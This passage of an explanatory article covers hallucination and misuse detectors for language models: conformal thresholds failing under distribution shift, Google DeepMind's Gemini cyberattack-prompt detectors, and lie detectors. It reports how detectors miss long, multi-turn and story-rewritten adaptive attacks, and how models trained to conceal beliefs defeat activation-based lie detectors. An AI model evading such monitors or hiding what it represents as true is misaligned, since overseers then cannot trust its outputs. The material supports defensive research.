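$$P\big(f(h) > \tau \mid \text{wrong}\big) \le \alpha.$$

With 99 wrong answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th-lowest confidence. If the new wrong answer comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the probability is 10%.

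The argument doesn't depend on a normal distribution or an accurate detector. A useless detector also meets the target, but it blocks about 90% of the correct answers along with the wrong ones. The 10% is an average over all questions, so results can be much worse on some topics than on others.

The argument assumes only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration answers together with the new one would not change their joint distribution. A distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the confidence scores of wrong answers are normally distributed, and on a new topic they are all one standard deviation higher. A threshold meant to let through 10% of wrong answers would then let through about 39%.

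Azizian and colleagues trained detectors on six datasets, set a threshold, and measured how many wrong answers got through on a seventh. Their target was at most 30%.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

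Standard conformal prediction met the target on average, but it let through at least 47% of wrong answers in the worst fifth of cases. The multi-task version, designed for differing tasks, kept that rate low in most cases but rejected three-quarters of the correct answers. Changing the threshold doesn't improve how a detector ranks answers, so the multi-task version let fewer wrong answers through by rejecting more answers overall.

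The assumption can fail even when the question stays the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studied language models that receive each other's answers. It used conformal prediction to build sets of candidate answers that should have contained the right one 90% of the time. When the other models all gave the same wrong answer, the sets contained the right one 74% of the time.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a version that edits answers instead of withholding them. It splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one against the retrieved documents, and deletes those below a threshold. All the remaining claims are guaranteed to be true with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They found that this guarantee failed to hold under distribution shifts or with misleading extra material, and that strict targets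 often led to the whole answer being deleted. The usual measure counts an empty answer as fully factual, so a system can meet its target without being useful.

Some newer methods try to account for shifts in the data. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, and came closer to its target than the standard method did on MMLU, a set of exam questions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested hallucination detection on changing mixtures of data. Its method and the standard one both caught roughly the intended share of hallucinations, but the standard method's results varied more. Reweighting is most promising when live traffic is a new mixture of familiar questions. It can't correct for a change in how a detector's scores relate to truth on a new task.

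### Production experience with Gemini

The most detailed account of a deployed hidden-state detector concerns misuse. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained detectors to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the detectors that Google now runs on Gemini. Although the labels don't indicate whether a statement is true, the engineering problems are similar to those in hallucination detection.

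Prompt length caused the worst failure. The training prompts were short, while the long test prompts ran to around a million tokens, mostly harmless code with an attack request inserted. A linear detector that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones, because the few suspicious tokens in a long prompt barely changed the average.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Adaptive attacks missed |
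|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention, short training prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, long prompts added | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Highest-scoring window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The attention detectors learn how much weight to give each token. Training one on long prompts solved the length problem but cost 22 times as much. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests did almost as well when trained only on short prompts. It calculates a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Taking a maximum can raise more false alarms on longer texts, because they offer more chances for one. One variant that used the highest single-token values flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

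The same dilution could affect a hallucination detector trained on short answers when it is applied to reports with one false date. Obeso and colleagues' detector avoids this by scoring each entity separately.

Better designs helped less with other shifts. The selected detector still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of the adaptive attacks, in which another model rewrote the request as a story. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't substantially reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

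They also combined the detector with a language model. The detector classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash still did slightly better than Flash alone. For hallucinations, the second stage could be a model with web search. But it would receive only the cases where the detector is unsure, so it couldn't correct mistakes that the detector makes with high confidence after the data shifts.

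When choosing their detector's threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. A medical service looking for false statements might well reverse that weighting.

### Lying and honest error

A model lies when it states something that it represents as false. It makes an honest error when it has learned something false, or when it has learned nothing on the subject and produces a plausible guess. A hallucination detector should flag false statements in both cases, while a lie detector should ignore honest errors. Labeling training data for hallucination requires checking whether each statement is true, and labeling it for lying also requires evidence of what the model represents as true. A detector's success at one task is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed at the other.

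Lie detectors also transfer poorly. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and used the models' written reasoning to confirm the hidden belief. A standard activation-based detector had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 when prompts told ordinary models to lie, but 0.52 on the models trained to conceal. A detector that reads the hidden state as the model answers "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65, and a classifier based on token probabilities fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The standard detector's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a badly placed threshold explains part of its drop. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

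### Where a narrow detector is a reasonable choice

A detector is easiest to justify when one language model does one task in a stable format, and the developer has labelled examples of that model's own output. For example, a company might use one to check tool calls, where SAPLMA scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on all four main models in OpenHalDet. The company can retrain the detector with each model update and keep checking a small random sample of calls. It can send new kinds of requests to a slower check until it has labels for them.

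The detector is also better suited to choosing which answers people review first than to certifying answers as safe. Before the shift in the opening example, reviewers who read the 1,350 flagged answers would find 400 errors, while the same number of random answers would contain about 68. That saves a lot of work even though most flags are false alarms. The 100 unflagged errors may be acceptable in a tool that drafts text for an editor, but they would be much harder to accept in one that gives patients drug doses with nobody checking.
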